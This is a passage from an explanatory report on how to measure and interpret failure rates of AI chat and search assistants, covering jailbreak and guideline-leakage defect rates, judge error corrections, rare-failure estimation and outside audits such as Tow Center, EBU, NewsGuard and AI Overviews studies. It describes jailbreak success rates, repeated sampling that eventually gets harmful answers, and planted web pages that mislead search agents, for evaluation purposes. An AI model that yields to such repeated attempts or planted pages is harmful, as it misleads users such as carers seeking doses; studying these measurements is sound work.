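| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Sexual content | 1.37% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Leaking protected text from songs | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
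| Leaking protected text from books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Leaking its guidelines after a jailbreak | 79.4% | 51.5% | 53% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The rates are high partly because the conversations target these failures. A violent-content rate of 17% therefore doesn't mean that one in six ordinary conversations with these models produced violent content.

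The researchers conclude that Models 2 and 3 may be more suitable for products than Model 1 because they leaked less protected material and were less likely to reveal their guidelines. The results for songs and guidelines support this, but Model 1 had half the defect rate of the others on books. A company planning to build an assistant for readers might reasonably weigh the results differently.

The paper doesn't give the number of conversations behind each rate, so a reader can't tell whether small differences in the table, such as 17.7% versus 17.1% for violence, are more than chance. The researchers suggest that Models 2 and 3 may have identical results on songs and books because the measurement set isn't detailed enough to separate them.

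Magooda and colleagues warn that all these rates are relative. A rate of 0% means only that the system didn't appear to fail any test in the current set, and it may still cause harm in the real world. They recommend using the rates to compare two systems on the same set, to compare safeguards, or to follow a known problem over time. If the dose test's rate fell from 1.2% to 0.4% after a fix, with the same conversations and judge, the team would have some evidence that the fix helped, but it still wouldn't know how many carers receive a wrong dose.

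The researchers also recommend treating the measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound on the real amount. This is a sensible precaution, because they think missing harmful text is probably worse than flagging harmless text by mistake, but it isn't a statistical guarantee. They acknowledge that the judge can also flag too much, and a set full of questions designed to cause trouble could easily produce a higher failure rate than ordinary use.

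Poor definitions are harder to notice than a noisy judge. Magooda and colleagues point out that a pipeline with badly designed templates and guidelines will still run without warning and produce a rate that looks normal. If someone copied the wrong strength into the guidelines for the fever syrup, the pipeline would flag correct answers and pass wrong ones, and the team couldn't tell from the failure rate alone.

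### The process for Copilot in 2026

The Copilot note of November 2026 describes a process similar to the one in the 2023 Bing document. Microsoft still measures jailbreaks, harmful content and ungrounded content, and still updates its pipelines whenever the product changes or someone proposes a new safeguard. But the two processes differ somewhat in who holds the conversations and who scores them.

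Microsoft now says it collects conversations from human participants as well as from an automated pipeline, in which language models adversarially test the product's policies. Using people addresses part of the problem with simulated users, although Microsoft's note doesn't specify how the company chooses the participants or what share of the conversations they supply.

People also score each new evaluation first, by reading the text or listening to the audio. Microsoft then converts the evaluation to automatic scoring by language models. For the dose test, this could mean that pharmacists label the first few hundred conversations before a model takes over. This order gives the team human labels to compare with the model's. The note doesn't specify how closely the two must match, or how often people recheck the model after the conversion. A later change to Copilot could produce answers unlike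 any that people scored.

Updating the measurement set also makes it harder to compare rates over time. Suppose the dose team adds 200 difficult conversations about siblings to its original 1,000, and the next version of the assistant fails in 24 of the 1,200. The defect rate has risen from 1.2% to 2%. But if only nine of those failures are in the original conversations, the rate there has fallen to 0.9%. The team needs to keep the original set and report its rate separately, or an assistant that got better at the original conversations will seem to have got worse.

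Microsoft has also automated more of the work that comes before the conversations. According to its 2026 report, a newer evaluation framework helps turn the definition of a risk into test questions, labels and a metric, with policy and subject experts involved. The company has also released ASSERT, an open-source framework that turns written descriptions of how a system should behave into tests that developers can run. With such tools, a new test takes less work to produce, but it is also easier to produce a large test from a poor definition, so the experts' role remains important.

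Microsoft tested Copilot Health with large-scale automated tests, designed with clinical and safety experts, and with human reviewers. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, assessed the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and overall safety. The dose test needs this kind of clinical expertise. Microsoft doesn't report how many unsafe answers these reviewers found.

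### Whether Microsoft has published the rates

Microsoft does not appear to have published a defect rate for Bing or Copilot from any of these pipelines. Its descriptions of them cover the method and metrics but include no results.

The company's other reports tend to describe results in words. Microsoft writes in the 2026 report that tests of Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, showed "a higher degree of resistance" to several risks, but it gives no percentage and doesn't say what the resistance was higher than. For one of its image generators, Microsoft says people reviewed more than 2,000 images and found only a very small number that were potentially harmful, but it doesn't say how many.

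European rules have produced more documents but no defect rates. Microsoft says in its *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for January to June 2026 that it tracks the precision, recall and error rate of the classifiers and filters that Bing applies to searches and prompts, but it publishes no values. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier caught. Microsoft (2025) made the same statement a year earlier, also without values. Such values would measure how well Bing screens what users type, not how often its answers are wrong.

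Microsoft may not think the law requires these figures. Both editions say that Bing's search and generative AI features don't generally carry out "content moderation" as the law defines it, and that Microsoft describes its safeguards as additional information.

In a separate report under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, Microsoft (2026) says its risk assessments rate the risks that remain in Bing after safeguards as "Low" in areas such as elections and public health. Without the measurements behind this judgement, an outsider can't tell what failure rate Microsoft considers low.

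The European Commission sent Bing a legally binding request for internal documents and data that an earlier response had left out, according to *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission suspected that Bing might have broken the law over risks from generative AI, including "hallucinations", or invented statements. A regulator can obtain data this way without the public seeing it.

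Microsoft has good reasons to be careful about publishing these numbers. If it announced that Copilot had a 1.2% defect rate for medicine doses, many people would take this to mean that 1.2% of carers get a wrong dose, which is the mistake Magooda and colleagues warn against. Publishing detailed test questions could also help attackers, and the questions could end up in the training data of later models. But Microsoft could publish the defect definition, the number of conversations, the change in the rate from one version to the next, and the judge's agreement with people without releasing the questions. Magooda and colleagues did publish that agreement for their groundedness test.

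## What a measured rate does and does not show

In the invented dose test, the judge flagged 12 of 1,000 conversations, or 1.2%. That percentage alone is not enough to show that the assistant is safer than a rival with a rate of 2%, or that about one carer in 80 gets a wrong dose.

### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the problem. In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. These percentages describe the people in the trial. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they use the percentages to estimate survival in a wider population. No doctor would accept a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, even from a huge trial.

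A failure rate is also an estimate of something wider than the test, namely the chance that the system fails in a certain kind of case. In Chouldechova and colleagues' framework, which they wrote mainly with attacks on chatbots in mind, three choices define this chance:

- the goal distribution, meaning which requests are of interest and how common each one is;
- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can change;
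- the success criterion, meaning exactly which answers count as failures.

The last part of the definition is a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal. In the dose test, the distribution is an equal number of questions about each of 20 medicines, the conditions are simulated carers asking in good faith, and the criterion is a clearly wrong dose. The team approximates the distribution with 1,000 conversations and the criterion with its judge's verdicts.

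Two rates are comparable if the quantities behind them are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate validly measures its own quantity. A comparison with a rival's 2% rate fails the first condition if that rate came from hostile users, and the second if a careless judge produced it.

Running the same test on two systems doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, since one developer may have trained its system on the test questions. The tests also don't have to be identical. A team that measures toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures for English and French, although both should follow the same definition. *Red Teaming*, an earlier workshop paper with the same argument, concluded that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems.

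None of this undermines the pharmacist's transcript, which can show that a failure is possible without a measured rate. Chouldechova and colleagues write that their argument applies mainly when somebody wants to compare numbers.

### How many attempts count as one

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

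**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10% after ten attempts, 39% after 50 and 98% after 392. The figure of 392 comes from the study mentioned earlier, in which researchers reported success on 89% of goals for their own method and 31% for a rival that had a single attempt. The gap may reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the method.

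Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of that study on two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They changed the sampling settings, including temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The share of single attempts that succeeded stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the answers became more varied.

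An average success rate does not show how the successes are spread across prompts. Suppose that 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. The share of prompts that succeed at least once is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 50. If all 100 prompts instead succeed one time in five, that share is again 20% after one attempt but almost 100% after 50.

In another experiment, the researchers took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent them to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. They asked for 50 responses to each prompt at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, the judge marked at least one response as a success. The published study had reported 31% for the same model with one response per prompt, and 88% for its best jailbreak. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the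 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should clearly have to beat plain repetition before anyone calls it effective. (The 160 include the mostly borderline political prompts described earlier.)

The right number of attempts to test depends on the user. A carer usually asks for the dose once, so the rate for a single attempt describes her risk. Somebody who wants help sedating a child can keep asking until the assistant answers, so the rate for many attempts is closer to that person's chance of success.

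### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss a real failure or flag a good answer. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result for single attempts:

**expected rate = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)**

Here, a is the true failure rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of acceptable answers that it flags.

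Suppose the dose team's judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01. If r is the flagged rate, rearranging the formula gives the true failure rate, a = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). With r = 0.012, a is about 0.22%. So the 1,000 conversations probably contain about two real failures, and ten of the 12 flags are false alarms. The judge wrongly flags only 1% of good answers, but there are so many good answers that these false alarms outnumber the real failures.

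Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes, it is the classic way to estimate prevalence from an imperfect measurement, and it dates from 1978. The result is very sensitive to the false positive rate when failures are rare. With 12 flags and a TPR of 0.9, the dose team would get these estimates:

| False positive rate | False alarms among the 12 flags | Estimated true failures per 1,000 |
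|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 12.2 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 7.8 |
| 1.0% | 10 | 2.2 |
| 1.2% | 12 | 0 |

To know which row applies, the team needs a calibration set, which consists of answers that people have labelled and the judge has scored. If pharmacists labelled 200 answers as acceptable and the judge flagged two of them, the estimated false positive rate would be 1%. But the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which includes the false positive rates in every row of the table. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore derives an interval for the corrected rate that accounts for the limited size of both the calibration set and the test.

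Because the judge flagged only 12 conversations, a pharmacist could read them all. That would remove the false alarms, leaving only the missed failures to estimate. Estimating how many the judge misses requires a set of known failures, and the red team's findings could provide some. But the estimate may be too low if failures that people noticed are also easier for a model to detect.

Judge errors can also reverse a comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the expected measured rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each. These figures imply that it flags 76% of successes and 16% of harmless answers from the first system, and 90% and 30% from the second.

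Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which changing the judge reversed which of two models looked safer against an attack. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

The flagged rate can fall between two versions of a product without any fall in the number of people given wrong answers. Suppose an assistant tells carers what dose of a medicine to give, and a judge flags the answers it considers wrong. If the next version copies its doses word for word from the medicine's leaflet, the judge could recognise them more easily and raise fewer false alarms. The flagged rate could then fall from 1.2% to 0.4%, even if just as many carers get the wrong dose.

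The statistical correction may not help if the team calibrates the judge on one system and reuses the result for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this problem using Youden's J, a measure of judge quality equal to TPR − FPR. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two systems. Fiedler tested two models on biology questions. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. In one case in these tests, reusing a calibration made the corrected comparison confidently favour the wrong model.

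Fiedler advises checking and reporting J separately for each system. This is good advice for comparing systems, but a high J doesn't make a judge good enough for detecting rare failures. The dose team's judge has a J of 0.89, far above those in Fiedler's biology tests, and most of its flags are still wrong.

### How much 1,000 conversations can establish

Even with a perfect judge, another 1,000 conversations would probably not produce exactly 12 failures. If the cases are independent, 12 failures in 1,000 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 2.1%. This interval accounts for chance in the sample but not for the judge's errors. If the judge has the error rates in the earlier example, the true failure rate is 0.22%, well outside the interval. A larger test would narrow the interval but leave it centered near the wrong rate.

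The cases aren't independent either. The test covers 20 medicines with 50 conversations each, and conversations about the same medicine tend to retrieve the same pages. If nine of the 12 failures concern one syrup, a single bad forum thread may have caused all nine. A different choice of medicines might have left that syrup out, or included two more like it.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review, dealt with a similar problem by resampling. The researchers had pairs of review comments from 82 scientific papers, and comments on the same paper are related. They drew 82 papers at random with replacement, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the result. They repeated this 10,000 times, varying the judge's error rates each time, and used the spread of the results as the confidence interval.

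The dose team can likewise resample its 20 medicines. If the three remaining failures concern three different medicines, this gives an interval of about 0.1% to 3.1% before any allowance for the judge. That is much wider than 0.7% to 2.1%, although the team ran just as many conversations. Repeating the same questions more often would hardly narrow it, so the team should add medicines instead.

Suppose a careful review finds no failures in 1,000 independent conversations. This doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero, a warning that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. In general, when no failures are found, the 95% upper limit is close to 3 divided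 by the number of cases, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

By the same rule, showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean cases. A large company may be able to afford to run that many conversations, but checking them would be harder. A judge with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 30,000 acceptable answers, and people would have to review each one before the team could call the result clean. The 3 million cases would also need to be independent, and repeating the dose test's 200 combinations of medicine and persona 15,000 times each would not make them so.

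*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that models that seem to have mastered a test can still differ greatly in reliability. A system that works 99.9% of the time fails 100 times as often as one that works 99.999% of the time. But the less reliable system has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent cases without a failure, so a perfect score does little to distinguish them.

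Kaur accepts many of the criticisms of safety tests but thinks it goes too far to call the tests nearly worthless. A modest test can be quite convincing if the failure is common enough. Finding no failures in 520 prompts favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only about 1.3. Before running a test, a developer can work out how large it must be to support a given claim.

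Kaur also argues that better probing can do more than a larger test when failures are rare. Suppose an attack method succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. A passive test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the method also succeeded against 90% of safe systems, its failure would carry no information. A tester therefore can't judge a method by its high attack success rate alone, and also needs to know how often it succeeds against safe systems. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and measuring the real ones would require systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

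### From bad pages to wrong answers

Many rates in this field measure susceptibility to bad pages. To get from there to prevalence in real use, a developer also needs the exposure, which is the chance that the search retrieves such a page:

**prevalence = exposure × susceptibility**

SafeSearch, a sandboxed test with planted pages, measured a susceptibility of 57.4% for GPT-4.1-mini in its deep research design. If one answer in 1,000 drew on a bad page like the planted ones, the prevalence would be 0.001 × 0.574, or about 5.7 unsafe answers per 10,000. If the exposure were one in 100,000, the prevalence would be about 5.7 per million. Both exposure rates are assumptions, and SafeSearch's results don't show which is closer to the real rate.

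A developer could estimate exposure by randomly sampling real searches from its own records and checking the retrieved pages. It doesn't need to judge the answers, but somebody has to decide which pages are bad. Counting every low-quality page would be wrong, because a system's susceptibility to a page from a content farm may be very different from its susceptibility to one written to deceive.

The formula covers only failures that involve a bad page, but an assistant can also misread a good leaflet. If that happened in one answer in 1,000, it would add about 10 unsafe answers per 10,000, more than the bad pages cause in the example.

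Multiplying average exposure by average susceptibility can also underestimate the rate of unsafe answers, because bad pages turn up more often in data voids, where systems probably resist them less well. Suppose that 1% of questions fall in data voids, where the exposure is 5% and the susceptibility 90%. For the other 99%, the exposure is 0.05% and the susceptibility 30%. The average exposure is about 0.1% and the average susceptibility about 31%, and multiplying them gives about 3 unsafe answers per 10,000 questions. Calculating the two groups separately and adding the results gives about 6. The developer should therefore measure susceptibility on the questions that bring up bad pages, or do the calculation separately for each group of questions.

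### Weighting by real traffic

The team estimates the failure rate in real use by multiplying each medicine's failure rate in the dose test by its share of real questions and adding up the results.

The shares can change the weighted rate a great deal. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 18% of the conversations about one fever syrup and about 0.3% of the rest. If that syrup accounts for 40% of real questions about children's doses, the weighted rate is about 7.4%. If it accounts for 1%, the weighted rate is about 0.5%. Both figures come from the same 1,000 conversations as the original 1.2%.

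Weighting also makes some parts of the test matter more than others. The syrup's 18% failure rate comes from nine failures in 50 conversations, so even with a perfect judge and independent cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 31%. If 40% of real questions are about the syrup, most of the uncertainty in the overall rate comes from those 50 conversations, and the team should run more syrup conversations.

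Chouldechova and colleagues say that real traffic can also make comparisons between subjects easier to interpret. Researchers often report that a model is more vulnerable in one subject than another, such as adult content compared with crime. Without a common standard of difficulty, such a gap may only mean that one set of questions was harder. If both sets are representative of the harmful requests that real users make, the comparison shows which subject produces more failures in typical use, though it doesn't show that the model is inherently weaker there.

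A new product has no traffic of its own. The dose team could borrow traffic shares from an older search engine, but people may ask a chatbot longer or more personal questions. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing test results with what monitoring finds after release, and using the differences to improve the tests. It likens this to medicine, where regulators collect reports of side effects that trials were too small or too narrow to reveal.

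Weights can't make up for missing questions. If the test has no questions about herbal remedies, no choice of weights for the 20 medicines will show how the assistant handles herbal remedies. The team can at least report what share of real questions its test covers.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

Researchers have recently developed ways to estimate rare failure rates without millions of samples. Most of these methods make the failure more common in a controlled way and then calculate how common it would be without the change.

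Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a single answer can miss. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models. When they took one response per request, with the model choosing its most likely next word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Another model judged the answers, and with that many samples even a tiny false positive rate could add a lot to the 74%. If the judge had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each acceptable answer, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if the model were perfectly safe.

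Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid taking 10,000 samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original assistant writes a particular wrong answer once in 10,000 times and the altered version writes it half the time. Each wrong answer from the altered version then gets a weight of 0.0002. In 500 samples, the tester would see about 250 wrong answers with a total weight of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original rate of one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original assistant, the tester would most likely have seen no wrong answers.

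Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, a reliable judge, and an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. Their experiments used fixed, single questions, and an accurate rate for one wording can be a poor guide to the rate for another. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 7 million, but it rose to about one in 700 for the worst of 25 rewordings.

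In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) start from a model that has had extra training to make a failure rarer. They reverse the effect of that training on the model's word probabilities, and keep going in the same direction until the failure is common. In their main example, an insecure way of comparing secrets such as passwords appeared in 124 of 1,024 samples. They then estimate how fast the failure rate falls as they undo the reversal, and extend that trend back to the trained model.

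Of 41 failure rates estimated from altered versions of the model, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. The method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled samples. It assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes at a steady pace between the altered model and the real one. When that assumption fails, the estimate can be well off. One was about an eighth of the direct count, and another was five times too high.

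Importance sampling on the same samples did better when the altered model made the same mistakes as the real one. When it didn't, some estimates were only 1% to 4% of the direct count, which would make a model look far safer than it is. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only one model, Qwen3-8B, on short pieces of code, so it isn't clear how well either approach would work for long answers about medicine.

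*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, not an altered one. It devotes more of its sampling to unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward a failure, and corrects for this afterwards. It identifies those answers using signals from inside the model. If the signals are poor, the extra sampling will go to the wrong answers.

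*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, most of them at Anthropic) uses a small set of questions to forecast the highest risk in a larger set. It estimates each question's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour and extrapolates from the ten highest. With 900 questions used to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were accurate to within a factor of ten. To save computing, most of these tests measured the probability of a fixed harmful sentence or keyword rather than of any harmful answer. The forecasts also assume that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, so the dose team's simulated carers would have to ask questions much as real carers do.

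The methods that examine a search product's internal model signals or probabilities are mainly useful to a developer with access to them, since an outside tester who can only type questions into Copilot can't use them. A developer could save the forum thread and the leaflet, give both to the model each time, and estimate how often the model doubles the dose, even if it does so only once in 100,000 answers. This would precisely measure the model's susceptibility to those pages. To learn how often the search retrieves the thread, the developer would still have to look at real searches.

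## Measuring live search systems from outside

A developer can sample its own search logs to estimate how often its product tells carers the wrong dose in real use. Outsiders don't have those logs, but they can put questions to the live product on known dates, save the answers and links, have people or models grade them by a written rule, and publish the share that failed. This tests the product the public uses, with its search, filters and standing instructions in place.

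What a measured rate means depends mostly on the choice of questions. One auditor might sample common searches, another might collect questions that earlier models got wrong, and a third might start from false rumours. Even if all three tested the same product on the same day and graded the answers carefully, they could report very different rates.

### Do the links support the sentences?

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to each of four products between late February and late March 2023, a few weeks after Bing Chat's launch. They saved the first reply to each question, and 34 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the replies with the linked pages.

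They measured citation recall, the share of sentences about the world that their links fully support, and citation precision, the share of links that support the sentence they are attached to. Suppose the carer gets a four-sentence answer in which only the first sentence, which states the dose, has links. One link goes to the leaflet, which gives that dose, and the other to a general page on fever, which doesn't. Recall is one sentence in four, or 25%, and precision is one link in two, or 50%.

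The raters also scored how useful each answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. YouChat accounts for much of the low recall, since the other three products averaged 65%. The raters found YouChat the most useful and Bing Chat the least, the reverse of their order on precision. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that Bing Chat's links were accurate because it often copied its sources closely, even when the copied text did not answer the question.

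Recall also depended on the questions. It was 63.4% for old Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia, and 44.3% for essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. An auditor who used only the first set would have reported much higher recall for the same four products than one who used only the second.

Neither measure tests whether an answer is true, so the 10 ml answer with its link to the forum post would pass both.

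### Tests of news answers

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University tested eight search products for the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into every product, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The products answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

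The Tow Center acknowledges that few people use a search assistant this way. Some publishers had also blocked some products from reading their sites, so the best response was sometimes to decline. ChatGPT never declined, and it misidentified 134 of its 200 articles. Copilot declined more often than it answered, which reduced its wrong answers but did not make it more useful. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers and more wrong answers than the free versions, so how they compare depends on which of the two an auditor counts.

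The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a test closer to ordinary use. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. They graded more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the report.

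The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems, such as attributing a claim to the wrong broadcaster, appeared in 31%. The Sofia Globe's *AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time* reports major accuracy problems in 20% of answers, so the 45% in its headline is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

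Overall, 45% of the answers had significant issues, but a stricter grader could have reported a far higher figure. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that 81% had some problem when minor ones are counted. ASIS also compares the results with a BBC study from February 2025, in which 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues. The later figure was 37%, presumably for the BBC's part of the new study since it differs from the overall rate, which suggests some improvement within a few months. EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

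NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with prompts drawn from a catalogue of provably false claims, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

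beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard as saying that the chatbots also stopped refusing to answer, with refusals falling from 31% to zero. If all responses that neither refused nor gave false information rejected the false claim, the share rejecting it rose from 51% to 65% over the year in which the rate of false information nearly doubled. A NewsGuard audit in seven languages, by Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, counted refusals as failures. By that definition, the English failure rate would have fallen from 49% to 35%. A false answer may well be worse for users than a refusal, so the 35% is still a fair cause for concern, but "nearly doubles" describes only part of the change.

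Differences between chatbots are also uncertain in a test this small. The Decoder gives rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in August 2025, which match three and five failures in 30 prompts. If each chatbot did get 30 prompts, the 95% intervals are about 2% to 27% for Claude and about 6% to 35% for Gemini, too wide to rank one above the other. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims and found a rate of more than 28%. The claims were new, so part of the fall from 35% may be because they were easier to recognise.

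### A comparison with ordinary search

Most audits don't show whether people would have done better with a plain list of links. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that tried to find out. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. For example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery, so one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. The team put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

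NPR's reviewers counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the body, and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. NPR also compared chatbots and AI summaries with ordinary search by how often each completely failed to challenge the false story. Chatbots failed less often than pages of search results, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

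The comparison was generous to ordinary search, because a results page passed if at least one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, though the user might never have clicked that link. The finding in favour of chatbots is therefore fairly convincing for questions of this kind. The evidence on individual summaries is weaker. Bing's summaries mostly failed to debunk the stories, but they appeared for fewer than half of the questions, so that result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

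### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

Three teams published large measurements of AI Overviews in 2026. One of them, the AI start-up Oumi, tested AI Overviews for the New York Times using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI. The set includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed to answer correctly, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

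The answers were correct more often than their cited sources fully supported them. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, describes 1,609 Gemini 3 answers whose cited passages Oumi could retrieve. Of these, 39% were correct and had support for every claim, and another 52% were correct but contained at least one claim that the passages did not support.

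The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that were unsupported rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. These figures match a comparison of only 158 questions in Webb's account, but there they are shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The rise is probably not due to chance, even with so few questions, but the news reports cover far more searches (4,326).

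Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. They split those overviews into 98,020 claims and used a Grok model to compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The model judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported. Most of these were claims that no cited page mentioned, and 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. Human checkers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed.

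Some of the 11% comes from the method. Weather pages had often changed by the time Xu and colleagues saved them, so a correct temperature could look unsupported. They also didn't collect the social media and video posts that some overviews cited. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

The third team looked at health. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking schemes written by doctors. In results collected between 16 and 18 September 2026, AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. After correcting for the errors of their automated judge, the team estimated that the linked pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%). In one case, a parent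 asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the linked pages contained.

GPT-4.1 then graded the answers using the doctors' marking schemes. The answers earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content rather than false statements. On emergency questions, 94.9% of answers directed the user to care with suitable urgency. But for 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the answers to those questions made such a claim. That is roughly 460 answers, or 13% of all those graded, so the 22.2% rate does not apply to health answers in general.

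Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well the links supported an answer and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews with no links scored about as well as the others. The model may be relying mostly on what it learned in training, or finding links after it has written the answer. Either way, an auditor can't use citation support as a substitute for checking the medical content.

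### Why the percentages can't be ranked

| Study | Question source | Unit counted | Definition of failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
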